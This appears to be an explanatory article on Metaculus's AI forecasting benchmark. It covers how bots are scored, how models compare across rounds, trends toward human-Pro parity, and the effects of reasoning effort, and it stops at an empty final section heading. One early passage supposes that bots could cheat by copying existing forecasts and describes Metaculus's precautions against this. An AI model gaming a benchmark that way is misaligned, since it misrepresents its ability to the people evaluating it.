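# Comparing Frontier Language Models as Forecasters in the Metaculus AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament

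## How Metaculus sets up and scores the comparison

Metaculus is an online platform where people assign probabilities to future events, such as election results and petrol prices, and receive scores once the outcomes are known. By Metaculus's count, its users have made more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions over twelve years. In July 2024 it opened a tournament for bots, which are programs that read a question and submit a forecast without human help. Outside developers compete for prize money, and Metaculus enters simple bots of its own that are not eligible for prizes. Each of these Metac Bots sends the question to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with the same written instructions. The bots differ mainly in which model they use, so their scores can be used to compare the models. Metaculus ran four such bots at the end of 2024 and 65 in spring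 2026.

The tournaments were quarterly at first and now run three times a year. Since February 2026 they have been part of FutureEval, a benchmark that, according to Metaculus, also includes a running leaderboard of models and a human baseline. For the baseline, Metaculus pays forecasters with strong records, whom it calls "Pros", to answer about 100 of the questions in each tournament.

Metaculus asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. A question about last year's election would test a model's memory as much as its foresight. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes the same point about ForecastBench, a separate benchmark that also uses open questions. Bots could still cheat by copying existing forecasts. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, Metaculus' 2024 method paper, describes precautions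 against this, including hiding the human forecasts while a question is open and favouring questions that have no counterpart on other forecasting sites.

Live questions can't be used to test next year's models under the same conditions, because the answers will be public by then. Each round therefore needs new questions, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the scores comes from comparing results across different questions.

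### One question from start to finish

One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Bots had 90 minutes to answer such questions. One of them was metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews, whose name gives its model (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length) and its news source. Metaculus describes the short routine in its report on that round.

The bot collects the question's title, some background and the exact rules for what will count as a yes. It runs one search on AskNews, a news search service, and gets back several paragraphs of summary. Its code pastes all this, with today's date, into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and presents the news as the work of a research assistant. Before answering, the model has to write down

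- how much time remains until the outcome is known,
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed,
- a scenario that leads to a no,
- a scenario that leads to a yes.

The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly, and an instruction to give a probability between 0 and 100% on the last line. The bot runs this prompt five times, combines the five probabilities into one and submits it. Repetition helps because a model's answer varies from run to run.

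The advice about the status quo suits the questions, because most of the yes/no ones resolved to no (80% in the second quarter of 2025 and 67% in spring 2026).

Because the bot adds so little else, the model's forecast depends heavily on that one news summary. In 2024 the GPT-4o bot put 99% on Tim Walz ceasing to be the Democratic candidate for vice president within weeks. Its news had not mentioned that Walz was already the candidate, and the bot misread the question. Metaculus judged at the time that bad information, rather than bad reasoning, was a big source of its bots' errors. A Metac Bot's score therefore measures how well a model forecasts from a given news summary, rather than how well it could forecast with every tool available.

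### The spot peer score

All Metaculus scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This log score is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it drops faster and faster as the probability approaches zero. It is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by submitting the probability they believe.

The peer score turns this into a comparison. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. For a question with N forecasters, where forecaster i gave probability p<sub>i</sub> to the actual outcome,

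$$\text{peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln p_j\right)$$

"Spot" means that Metaculus scores the forecast at a single moment, here when the question closes, instead of averaging over the question's lifetime. On numeric questions, the bot submits a probability curve, and the score uses the curve's height at the true value in place of p.

Suppose three bots put 80%, 60% and 40% on yes.

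| Forecast for yes | Log score if yes | Peer score if yes | Peer score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +49 | −90 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +6 | +14 |
| 40% | −0.92 | −55 | +75 |

If the answer is yes, the first bot's log score of −0.22 is 0.49 higher than the other two bots' average of −0.71. Multiplying that difference by 100 gives the bot a score of +49. The scores on each question add up to zero, apart from rounding, so 0 is the average score.

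With only two forecasters, the formula simplifies to 100 × ln(p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>), which Metaculus calls the head-to-head score. A single confident miss can lower this score sharply. If one bot gives an event a 2% chance, its rival gives it 20%, and the event happens, the first bot scores 100 × ln(0.02/0.20), or about −230. If the event doesn't happen, the first bot scores only 20. A round has around 300 questions, so the miss alone lowers the bot's average against its rival by about 0.8 points. That is enough to change the rankings, since second and fourth place among the Metac Bots of spring 2026 were half a point apart.

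In 2024, a Metac Bot running on Anthropic's Claude gave a song a 1% chance of winning an MTV award, while the median bot gave it 62%. The song won, and the bot scored −383. Metaculus limits such losses by keeping yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible peer score on a yes/no question is −691.

Related questions increase the effect of luck on scores, because one surprise counts several times. Metaculus therefore gives them lower weights. In its 2024 scheme, each of N logically linked questions has a weight of log<sub>2</sub>(N+1)/(N+1), so three questions about different thresholds for the same quantity each have a weight of one half. Partway through the first round, applying weights moved the GPT-4o bot from 13th place to 6th, in part because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Metaculus took this as a sign that a lot of noise remains even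 after more than 100 questions.

### Sums, averages and scores from different rounds

Tournaments rank bots by the weighted sum of their peer scores, and a bot scores 0 on any question it does not answer. Ranking by average would let a bot win by getting lucky on a handful of questions. In spring 2026, one entrant answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions and placed 41st by sum, though its average would have put it in the top five. The sum has a drawback for comparing models, because missing a question tends to lower a strong bot's total and raise a weak bot's. The average per answered question is the better guide as long as the bots answered nearly the same questions.

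Neither number can be compared across rounds. If a fourth bot that puts 95% on yes joins the example above, the bot at 80% scores +27 instead of +49, and the bot at 60% falls from +6 to −11, though neither changed its forecast. Every round has a different field, so a model that forecasts as well as before scores lower as better bots join. Even within one round, a Metac Bot has two averages, because Metaculus calculates one against all entrants and another against the Metac Bots alone. Ranks also depend on the field. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus points out that each newcomer starts in the middle of the table with 0 points, so late arrivals and early dropouts shift everyone else's rank.

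Peer scores cope well with changes in question difficulty. At the end of 2024, Metaculus deliberately asked more uncertain questions, and the best bots' scores against a fixed baseline of pure chance fell from 62 to 29. Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking* attributes the drop to the questions and treats peer scores as largely unaffected by it, since a hard question is hard for everyone.

The model leaderboard uses a skill score to account for changes in which models compete. Metaculus calculates it from head-to-head scores, which compare two models on the questions both answered, and sets GPT-4o's score to 0. In the simplest case, if model A beats GPT-4o by 10 points per question in one year and model B beats A by 5 points per question in the next, B's skill score is about 15, even if B and GPT-4o never answered the same questions. Only forecasts from a model's first year count, because a model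 tends to forecast worse as its training data ages. GPT-4o's own forecasts therefore stopped counting during 2025. Newer models can be compared with GPT-4o only through the models in between, and errors in each comparison can add up.

### What changes besides the model

The bots' working conditions changed between rounds. The first bots got their news from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Metaculus switched to AskNews in the fourth quarter of 2024 and believed that this improved the bots. The first two rounds had only yes/no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025 and made small changes to the prompt. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o under the same name, which makes the GPT-4o bot less reliable as a fixed point of comparison, a role Metaculus has tentatively given it. Head-to-head scores can account for a change in question type, because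 it affects both bots, but not for a change in only one of the models.

Conditions also differ within a round. Metac Bots miss questions when a provider's service fails or when the code cannot read a model's answer. In spring 2026 the average Metac Bot forecast on 307 of 327 questions, a total that includes 30 which Metaculus later annulled. On numeric questions, Metaculus's system rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability inside the permitted range. Weaker models make this mistake more often, so they avoid their very worst scores, which probably makes them look a little closer to the strong models than they are. The problem may have been larger in the second quarter of 2025, when the prompt did not state the range.

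Giving every model the same prompt is a fair test only if the prompt suits them all equally, and some evidence suggests that prompts do not. For *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Metaculus staff used a program to search for better prompts. Those that worked best for GPT-4.1 also did well on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. The standard prompt has changed little since 2024, when *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered developers a template built around GPT-4o, so it may well favor OpenAI's models slightly. Metaculus concedes that the prompt may suit some models better than others, but adds that its other research found that prompts matter less for stronger models.

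### Comparing two bots on the same questions

Metaculus usually publishes each Metac Bot's average score with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how far luck in the choice of questions could have moved the average. Two bots can differ by more than luck would readily explain even when their intervals overlap, so the common check for overlap is too strict. For example, if one bot averages 11 points and another 5, each plus or minus 4, their intervals overlap, running from 7 to 15 and from 1 to 9. But if their scores are unrelated, the interval for the difference is 6 plus or minus 5.7, which excludes zero, because good luck for one bot and bad luck for the other would have to coincide to produce the whole gap.

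The better method is to subtract one bot's score from the other's on every question and calculate the average and the interval from those differences. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. If SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> are the standard errors of the two averages and ρ is the correlation between the bots' scores, then

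$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B$$

The same questions are usually hard for both models, so ρ is positive and the error is smaller. If ρ is 0.5, the interval in the example narrows to plus or minus 4. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang showed in 2025 that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

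Peer scores already subtract the field's average on each question, which removes much of the variation that two bots' scores share. The remaining correlation comes from particular bots tending to err together, perhaps because their models are closely related. For some pairs the correlation may be negative, which makes the paired interval wider than the unpaired one, but the paired interval is still the correct one to use. The size of the field hardly matters, since the difference between two bots' peer scores on a question is their head-to-head score times N/(N−1), where N is the number of bots. This factor is about 1.02 for 65 bots.

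Metaculus uses a paired test to compare the best bots with the Pros. For the Metac Bots, readers mostly have only a separate interval for each bot, though the underlying forecasts are public for at least some rounds. Even in a paired test, a winner picked after seeing the results may lead only by chance. Sixty-five bots make 2,080 pairs, and if all 65 forecast equally well, about a hundred of those pairs would still differ "significantly" by chance.

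## Do newer models forecast better?

In each of the five rounds in the table, the best Metac Bot ran a model released within the previous few months or, for o3, around the start of the round.

| Round | Metac Bots | All bots | Questions | Best model among the Metac Bots | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 3 | 55 | 255 | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Q4 2024 | 4 | 44 | 402 | o1-preview | Sept 2024 |
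| Q1 2025 | 11 | 45 | 424 | o1 | Dec 2024 |
| Q2 2025 | 42 | 96 | 348 | o3 | April 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | 65 | 173 | 297 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | Nov 2025 |

All five are OpenAI models. This fits the suspicion that the standard prompt slightly favors OpenAI's models, though in 2024 their only competitor was Anthropic's Claude.

### The first four rounds

The early comparisons were small. In the third quarter of 2024, GPT-4o finished 4th of all 55 bots and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13th, though Metaculus noted that their intervals overlapped considerably. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, came last and was significantly worse than both. Metaculus had expected it to lose to GPT-4o, but not by so much.

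The next round had four Metac Bots:

| Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.6 | 1 to 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3.6 | −1.9 to 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | −3.6 to 6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | −9.9 | −17.6 to −2.2 |

Metaculus concluded that newer models forecast better. The ranking doesn't quite follow release dates, since GPT-4o outscored the newer June Claude and o1-preview outscored the newer October Claude. The best evidence in the table is the comparison between the two Claudes, which share a name. The October version scored 13.5 points higher than the June version, and their intervals narrowly avoid overlapping.

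In early 2025 the o1 bot won the tournament overall, ahead of 34 outside entrants. Wilson and Bash (2025) remark in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* that models ranked high on general AI leaderboards also seemed to forecast better. But o1's first place depended on the numeric and multiple-choice questions that Metaculus had just introduced. On the yes/no questions alone, outside bots took the top spots. Most makers of the outside bots had avoided o1 because of its price, so its overall win was partly over cheaper models.

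The clearest result came in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus found that the o3 bot significantly outperformed the best Metac Bot running any other model. Metaculus called o3 the best model but added that the prompt may have suited it better than the others. The spring 2026 winner did not have such a clear lead.

### The GPT-4o bot as a control

Metaculus used the nearly unchanged GPT-4o bot to gauge how much the standard had risen, since a run of new winners doesn't show that. The bot finished 4th of 55 in its first round, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Wilson and Bash took the first three results as a sign that individual bots were getting better.

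GPT-4o's fall in rank is large, but it's hard to say what caused it. Metaculus lists changes in model version, news source, prompt and question types as caveats. The biggest drop, from 17th to second to last, came in the round that introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4o may have been bad at those. In the next round, it finished above 14 bots instead of one. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot shows a much less consistent trend. It placed 13th of 55, then 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96. Measured against that bot, the field would seem to have got much better in late 2024 and then somewhat worse.

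Even a perfect control would show only that the field of bots had improved. It could not isolate the effect of newer models, because the field includes outside developers who were improving their software as well as their models. Metaculus concluded that there was "weak evidence" that bots had become better at yes/no questions, which seems about right.

### Old and new models in spring 2026

Running old and new models on the same questions is a better test. Metaculus did this on a large scale in spring 2026. The table shows the top 12 Metac Bots of that round, scored only against other Metac Bots, followed by three others. The last column gives skill scores from the running leaderboard, where GPT-4o is 0.

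| Model | Release | Spring 2026 average (95% interval) | Leaderboard, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 high | Nov 2025 | 11.32 (7.18 to 15.45) | 16.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 high | Sept 2025 | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) | 14.91 |
| GPT-5.2 high | Dec 2025 | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) | 13.38 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 8.46 (5.18 to 11.74) | 13.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 reasoning | Dec 2025 | 7.22 (3.84 to 10.60) | 10.07 |
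| Grok 4.1 Fast high | Nov 2025 | 6.93 (2.83 to 11.03) | – |
| GPT-4.1, optimized prompt | April 2025 | 6.84 (3.10 to 10.57) | – |
| o4-mini high | April 2025 | 6.61 (2.52 to 10.70) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 12.03 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 6.17 (2.51 to 9.84) | 9.88 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 reasoning | Aug 2025 | 5.89 (1.79 to 10.00) | 10.17 |
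| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 4.56 (1.33 to 7.79) | 13.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 high | Nov 2025 | not in the top 12 | 19.54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | not in the top 12 | 18.04 |

Three models from April 2025 placed in the top eight, ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.2, which came out eight months later. The o3 bot came 4th, 2.9 points behind the winner. That gap has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.3 points if the two bots' scores are unrelated, so chance could easily account for it. Metaculus likewise found it hard to call GPT-5.1 the best model.

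The differences are easier to see between models released further apart. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, averaged 3.23 with the same news source, and its successors from August and December averaged 5.89 and 7.22. Their intervals overlap, but the newer versions scored higher, as expected. GPT-5.1 high, released ten months after R1, scored 8.1 points higher than R1, plus or minus 5.4. A single round of about 300 questions is apparently enough to distinguish models from the beginning and the end of a year, but usually not models from neighbouring months.

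The newest models of that spring are missing from the top of the table. Metac Bots keep the same model all season, while outside developers can switch. Nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4, and no other feature in the survey correlated more strongly with a bot's score (0.42). That correlation isn't significant once Metaculus allows for the 33 features it tested, and developers who adopt a new model within weeks probably maintain their bots well in other ways too. When Metaculus asked developers what others could learn from them, one theme in the replies was that newer models may not forecast better.

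### The running leaderboard

The leaderboard on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* combines results from most open Metaculus questions instead of a single round. In a copy saved on 17 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first among the models, Gemini 3 Pro second and GPT-5.1 high third. Two unlabelled scores, 36.00 and 22.38, are above them. The first is evidently the Pros' score, since *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the Pros at 36 on Metaculus' graph. The second is presumably the Community Prediction, which combines all Metaculus users' forecasts.

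The two lists agree well for several models. GPT-5.2 high is 2.7 points behind GPT-5.1 high on both, and o3 is 2.9 points behind in the tournament and 2.5 on the leaderboard. The leaderboard probably uses many of the same questions as the tournament, which would make this agreement less impressive.

Opus 4.5 is the exception. Metaculus lists it among the models it ran in the spring round, at two levels of reasoning effort, but it is missing from the top 12. If the ranking follows the averages, its high-effort version scored below 5.89, at least 5.4 points behind GPT-5.1 high. On the leaderboard, it is 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.1 high. Skill scores are on roughly the same scale as peer scores, so the two results differ by about 9 points, which is a lot even for noisy data. Missed questions could explain the difference if Metaculus ranked the bots by total score, as it does in the main tournament.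 Otherwise, the most likely reasons are the different mix of questions and a small number of resolved forecasts for a model that was then about half a year old. Checking the forecasts themselves would settle the matter, but until someone does, Opus 4.5's first place is not very secure. The same goes for Gemini 3 Pro, which is also missing from the spring top 12.

Newer models do not always score much higher than their predecessors on the leaderboard. At standard effort, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August) and GPT-5.1 (November) are nearly level, with scores of 13.61, 13.71 and 13.74. Anthropic's scores rose much more, from 12.28 for Opus 4.1 in August to 19.54 for Opus 4.5 in November, though the later bot also had twice the reasoning budget.

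New models take a while to appear because Metaculus adds a model only when that model has enough forecasts for comparison. The newest models in the June copy date from December 2025. Astral Codex Ten describes Google's Gemini 3.1 as the state of the art on Metaculus's graph in May 2026, but the June copy doesn't include that model.

### The age of the training data

A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, and some of its lead may come from that rather than from better judgement. A model whose training data ends in 2023 has to get facts such as who now runs a country or what a normal petrol price is from one news summary. Metaculus cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark that tests models on daily news. Performance on it fell over four years by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced this decline but did not eliminate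 it.

The leaderboard's one-year limit on forecasts reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When a new model enters, the models it is compared with have been forecasting for up to a year, so the new model tends to have more recent data in every comparison that links one generation to the next. Over several generations, these small advantages could add up to a noticeable part of the measured progress.

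The spring results suggest that having more recent training data is not the main factor. o3 was released in April 2025, so its training data was at least nine months old when the round began, yet it matched GPT-5.2 high. The Daily Oracle figures also show a loss of only about 5% a year in accuracy on true/false questions, and the Metac Bots get current news. However, accuracy on those questions doesn't convert into peer scores, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of older training data.

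Metaculus's own data should make it possible to measure how much a model's forecasts worsen as its training data ages, by comparing one unchanged model with the Pros from round to round. The Pros are always up to date, so a steady decline relative to them would show the effect of ageing, provided that the Pros themselves did not improve. The GPT-4o bot comes closest to such an experiment, but too much else about it changed. Whether any advantage of newer models comes from fresher data or better reasoning matters little to someone who only wants the best forecasts today, but it matters a good deal for predicting how well future models will forecast. Fresh data gives each new model the same temporary advantage and doesn't accumulate the way better reasoning would.

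### The trend line and June 2027

Metaculus also plots the skill scores against release dates and fits a trend only to "frontier" models, those that raise the best score. In May 2026, it estimated that the trend was rising by about 0.9 points a month and that the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros. By extending this trend, it expected single-prompt bots to pass the Pros around June 2027.

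At first sight the arithmetic looks wrong, since 16 points at 0.9 a month take about 18 months, and 18 months from May 2026 is November 2027. But the graph uses release dates, so the count has to start when the best model came out. For Opus 4.5 that was late November 2025, and with the June scores

$$\frac{36.00-19.54}{0.9}\approx 18.3\ \text{months},$$

which leads to early June 2027. The date is therefore when a model as good as the Pros would come out. The leaderboard would confirm it some months later, after enough questions had resolved.

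The starting point matters as much as the slope. Astral Codex Ten extended the trend line instead of counting from the best model, and estimated that the best specialised bots would score about 31 in July 2026, including nine months of progress from their added software. Subtracting that progress leaves plain models at about 23. At 0.9 points a month, they would reach 36 in the autumn of 2027.

A straight line also assumes a constant pace. From GPT-4o to o3 high, the best score rose 14.5 points in 11 months, or 1.3 a month. From o3 high to Opus 4.5, it rose 5.1 points in a little over seven months, or 0.7 a month. At the slower rate, the Pros would keep their lead until late 2027. The difference between these rates is weak evidence of a slowdown, because an error of two points in either model's score would change the second rate by almost 0.3, and Opus 4.5's score is doubtful.

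A trend line fitted only to the record holders would rise even if every new model were equally good, because more entrants mean more chances for a lucky high score. With random errors of about 2 points per model, going from 5 models to 20 would raise the expected maximum by about 1.4 points. That is a small part of the total rise, but it amounts to a month and a half of progress on the trend line.

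The human baselines can also change, because Metaculus recalculates them as new questions come in and the Pros can use language models too. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved human accuracy by 24 to 28%.

Bots built on newer models have not placed steadily higher against ordinary human forecasters so far. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for human forecasters that bots also enter, the o1 bot came 25th out of 617 in early 2025. Metaculus reports later placings among the forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. The Gemini 2.5 Pro bot was 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 in the fall, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 bot was 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. The Gemini bot's two placings differ more from each other than either does from the Claude bot's. A Cup has only about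 fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the placings.

Another benchmark suggests that the 2027 date may be too late. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated a linear trend on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and expected models to match superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. The comparison is loose because the leading system combines several models with its own search process, and because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

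Specialised bots have also nearly closed the gap with the Pros in Metaculus's own tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the team of the ten best bots only 0.26 points per question behind the Pros, a difference well within chance. Those bots had to qualify from a field of 274, and their result is little evidence of when a plain model with a single prompt will do as well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November, Alexander (2026) estimates that plain models are about six months behind specialised ones and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. For plain models to reach the Pros' 36 points by then, the best score would have to rise by about 1.25 points a month after Opus 4.5. That is faster than the fitted trend, but about as fast as the rise from GPT-4o to o3.

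## Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, entered the tournament in late 2024. Many of them let the user choose how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", though not every model offers all seven. Higher levels are meant to give better answers, but they are slower and use more text.

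Running the same model at two levels of reasoning effort gives better evidence of whether reasoning helps than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The reasoning model can forecast better because of other differences between the two.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

At the end of 2024, the o1-preview bot averaged 6.6 points and the GPT-4o bot averaged 1.3. If their scores are unrelated, the 5.3-point gap has a margin of error of 7.4 points, so chance could explain it. Even a clear win wouldn't show that reasoning was the cause, because OpenAI also released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o and trained it differently.

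The later rounds have the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, advises developers to pick a current frontier reasoning model and rates the evidence for this as strong. Most of that evidence shows that the best available models do well. Nearly all of the best models were reasoning models by 2025, so the results provide little evidence about whether reasoning itself helps.

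In spring 2026, GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, averaged 6.84 with an optimized prompt. That was about level with the 6.61 of o4-mini high, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in the same month as GPT-4.1. But o4-mini is also cheaper and had the standard prompt, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

### Three pairs in 2025, and one spoiled pair

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus ran several models at two settings and called thinking "a mixed bag". The o1 bot did better at high effort than at its regular setting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with its thinking mode on than off, but o3 did worse at high effort.

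Three pairs are too few to support even that. If effort made no difference, the higher setting would still win at least two pairs out of three half the time. The o3 reversal was also probably small, because the two o3 bots placed third and fourth in Metaculus's list of the ten best bots on the questions the Pros did not answer.

Two bots running o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, should have provided another comparison, but both mistakenly submitted their forecasts through the high-effort bot's account. On each question, the later forecast overwrote the earlier one. Metaculus suspects that the high-effort bot usually submitted last because it takes longer, but could not easily confirm this. The account's score is therefore probably a fair measure of o3-mini at high effort, but there is no other o3-mini score to compare it with.

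### Eight pairs in spring 2026

In spring 2026 Metaculus ran a larger test, with a standard and a higher-reasoning bot for each of eight models. The higher setting won all eight pairs. These are the scores for three of them, with margins that assume the two bots' scores are unrelated:

| Model | High effort | Standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.32 | 4.56 | 6.8 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.94 | 6.20 | 2.7 ± 4.2 |
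| GPT-5.2 | 8.62 | 6.47 | 2.2 ± 4.5 |

Only the GPT-5.1 gap is larger than its margin. The true margins are probably narrower, because twin bots tend to make the same mistakes.

The other five models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. The high-effort Grok and o4-mini bots scored 6.93 and 6.61, while their standard versions missed the top 12, where the lowest score was 5.89. If the ranking follows the average scores, the high-effort versions outscored the standard ones by at least 1.0 points for Grok and 0.7 for o4-mini.

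Most of these gaps prove little on their own, so Metaculus used a sign test, which only counts wins. If effort made no difference, each pair would be a coin flip, and the chance of the higher setting winning all eight would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8=\frac{1}{256}\approx 0.004$$

Adding the three pairs from 2025 gives ten wins out of eleven. The chance of doing at least that well by coin flips is 12 in 2,048, or about 0.006, so the o3 result doesn't change the conclusion much.

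The calculation treats the pairs as independent, but Metaculus cautions that they are not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. If more reasoning makes models more cautious, and cautious forecasts happened to score well that spring, all eight high-effort bots would tend to win together, and eight wins would be hardly better evidence than one. The probability would be 0.03 if the eight pairs were equivalent to only five independent ones, and 0.06 if they were equivalent to four, which is above the usual threshold for significance.

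A sign test also gives a win by a tenth of a point the same weight as a win by seven points, so it can suggest that extra reasoning helps but can't measure how much. The result also depends on the choice of models. The eight did not include o3 or GPT-5, the two models that have each done worse at high effort in at least one comparison.

### No reasoning or less reasoning?

When a model had both a high-effort and a standard bot, only the high-effort bot's name shows its reasoning setting. If Metaculus left the standard bots on the model makers' defaults, "standard" meant different settings for different models.

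GPT-5.1 does not reason by default. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), its default effort is "none", a new option that makes it behave like a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* model page lists the same default. Claude models also reason at length only if the developer turns this on. DeepSeek V3.1 has thinking and non-thinking modes, and Grok 4.1 Fast comes in reasoning and non-reasoning versions. Moonshot sells the thinking version of Kimi K2 as a separately trained model, so if Metaculus used that one, it compared two different models.

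The exception is o4-mini, which always reasons, at medium effort by default. Its pair was therefore probably the only one of the eight that compared more reasoning with less, while the other seven most likely compared reasoning with none.

"None" is a slight exaggeration, because the standard prompt makes even a bot with reasoning switched off do some working on the page.

With this distinction, the results from 2025 look less contradictory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from having reasoning turned on. The o1 and o3 pairs compared medium effort with high, and they went in opposite directions. The June 2026 copy of Metaculus's running leaderboard fits the same pattern:

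| Model | Likely standard setting | High effort | Standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no reasoning | 14.91 | 12.03 | +2.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | no reasoning | 16.07 | 13.74 | +2.33 |
| o3 | medium | 14.47 | 13.61 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | medium | 13.59 | 13.71 | −0.12 |

Turning reasoning on seems to add 2 or 3 points, or about three months of progress on Metaculus's trend line of 0.9 points a month. Going from medium to high effort may add a point or nothing. Four pairs are too few to establish these effects, and the leaderboard doesn't independently confirm the spring results because the two probably share questions.

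A single round is unlikely to detect a gain as small as one point. Even if a paired comparison on 300 questions had a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points, narrowing it to plus or minus 1 would take nine times as many questions, or nine rounds.

The default setting only partly explains GPT-5.1's large gap in the spring. GPT-5.2 has the same default, yet its gap was a third as large. GPT-5.1's gap on the leaderboard is also about a third of its gap in the tournament. The high-effort bot came first out of 65, and a bot that comes first has usually had some luck. The real benefit of reasoning for GPT-5.1 is probably closer to 2 or 3 points than to 7.

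The defaults may also explain why OpenAI's models appear not to improve at standard effort. If GPT-5.1 did no reasoning at that setting, it matched o3 and GPT-5, which did, and that would be progress. At high effort, GPT-5.1 leads o3 by 1.6 points and GPT-5 by 2.5.

Even the same effort label can stand for different amounts of reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-5 at medium effort used about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) to answer a simple programming question, and GPT-5.1 at medium effort used about 50. OpenAI trained the newer model to use fewer tokens on easy tasks, and it does so even at high effort. Metaculus adds a number to some Claude bots' names, such as "32k", which appears to be a limit of about 32,000 reasoning tokens. A high-effort Claude bot and a high-effort GPT bot may therefore use very different amounts of reasoning on the same question.

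### Why it might help

ManticAI, a forecasting start-up that had the best outside bot in early 2025, told Wilson and Bash that reasoning models seem to give steadier predictions when asked repeatedly with the same information. It called this a minor factor in its choice of o3-mini, less important than the model's results in internal tests, price and speed.

Consistency does matter under a logarithmic score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A bot that answers 50% half the time and 90% the other half is right on average, but its expected score is about 12 points lower per question than that of a bot that always answers 70%. If the first bot averages five runs before submitting, the expected loss falls to about 2 points.

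Metac Bots already combine five runs, so they should gain less from a more consistent model than a bot that runs its model only once. A model can also be consistently wrong, so consistency can't be the whole explanation if reasoning really adds 2 or 3 points. The rest of the gain presumably comes from better use of the evidence, such as following a question's exact rules more closely, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

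In Metaculus's survey for the second quarter of 2025, one developer reported that five runs of o4-mini easily beat a single run of o1, a stronger and more expensive model, with the same prompts. The developer had the impression that one run of o1 performed as well as two or three of o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, so running a model several times evidently still helped even when it reasoned.

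Reasoning also can't supply a fact that is missing from the news summary. Another developer in that survey thought it was no longer difficult to get a bot to reason fairly well, and that the main bottleneck was finding all the necessary information. After the spring 2026 round, Metaculus likewise advised developers to work more on research than on reasoning. If they are right, that would help explain why high effort adds so little to medium effort. Once a model has worked through a few paragraphs of news with reasonable care, it may have little left to learn from them.

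### What it costs

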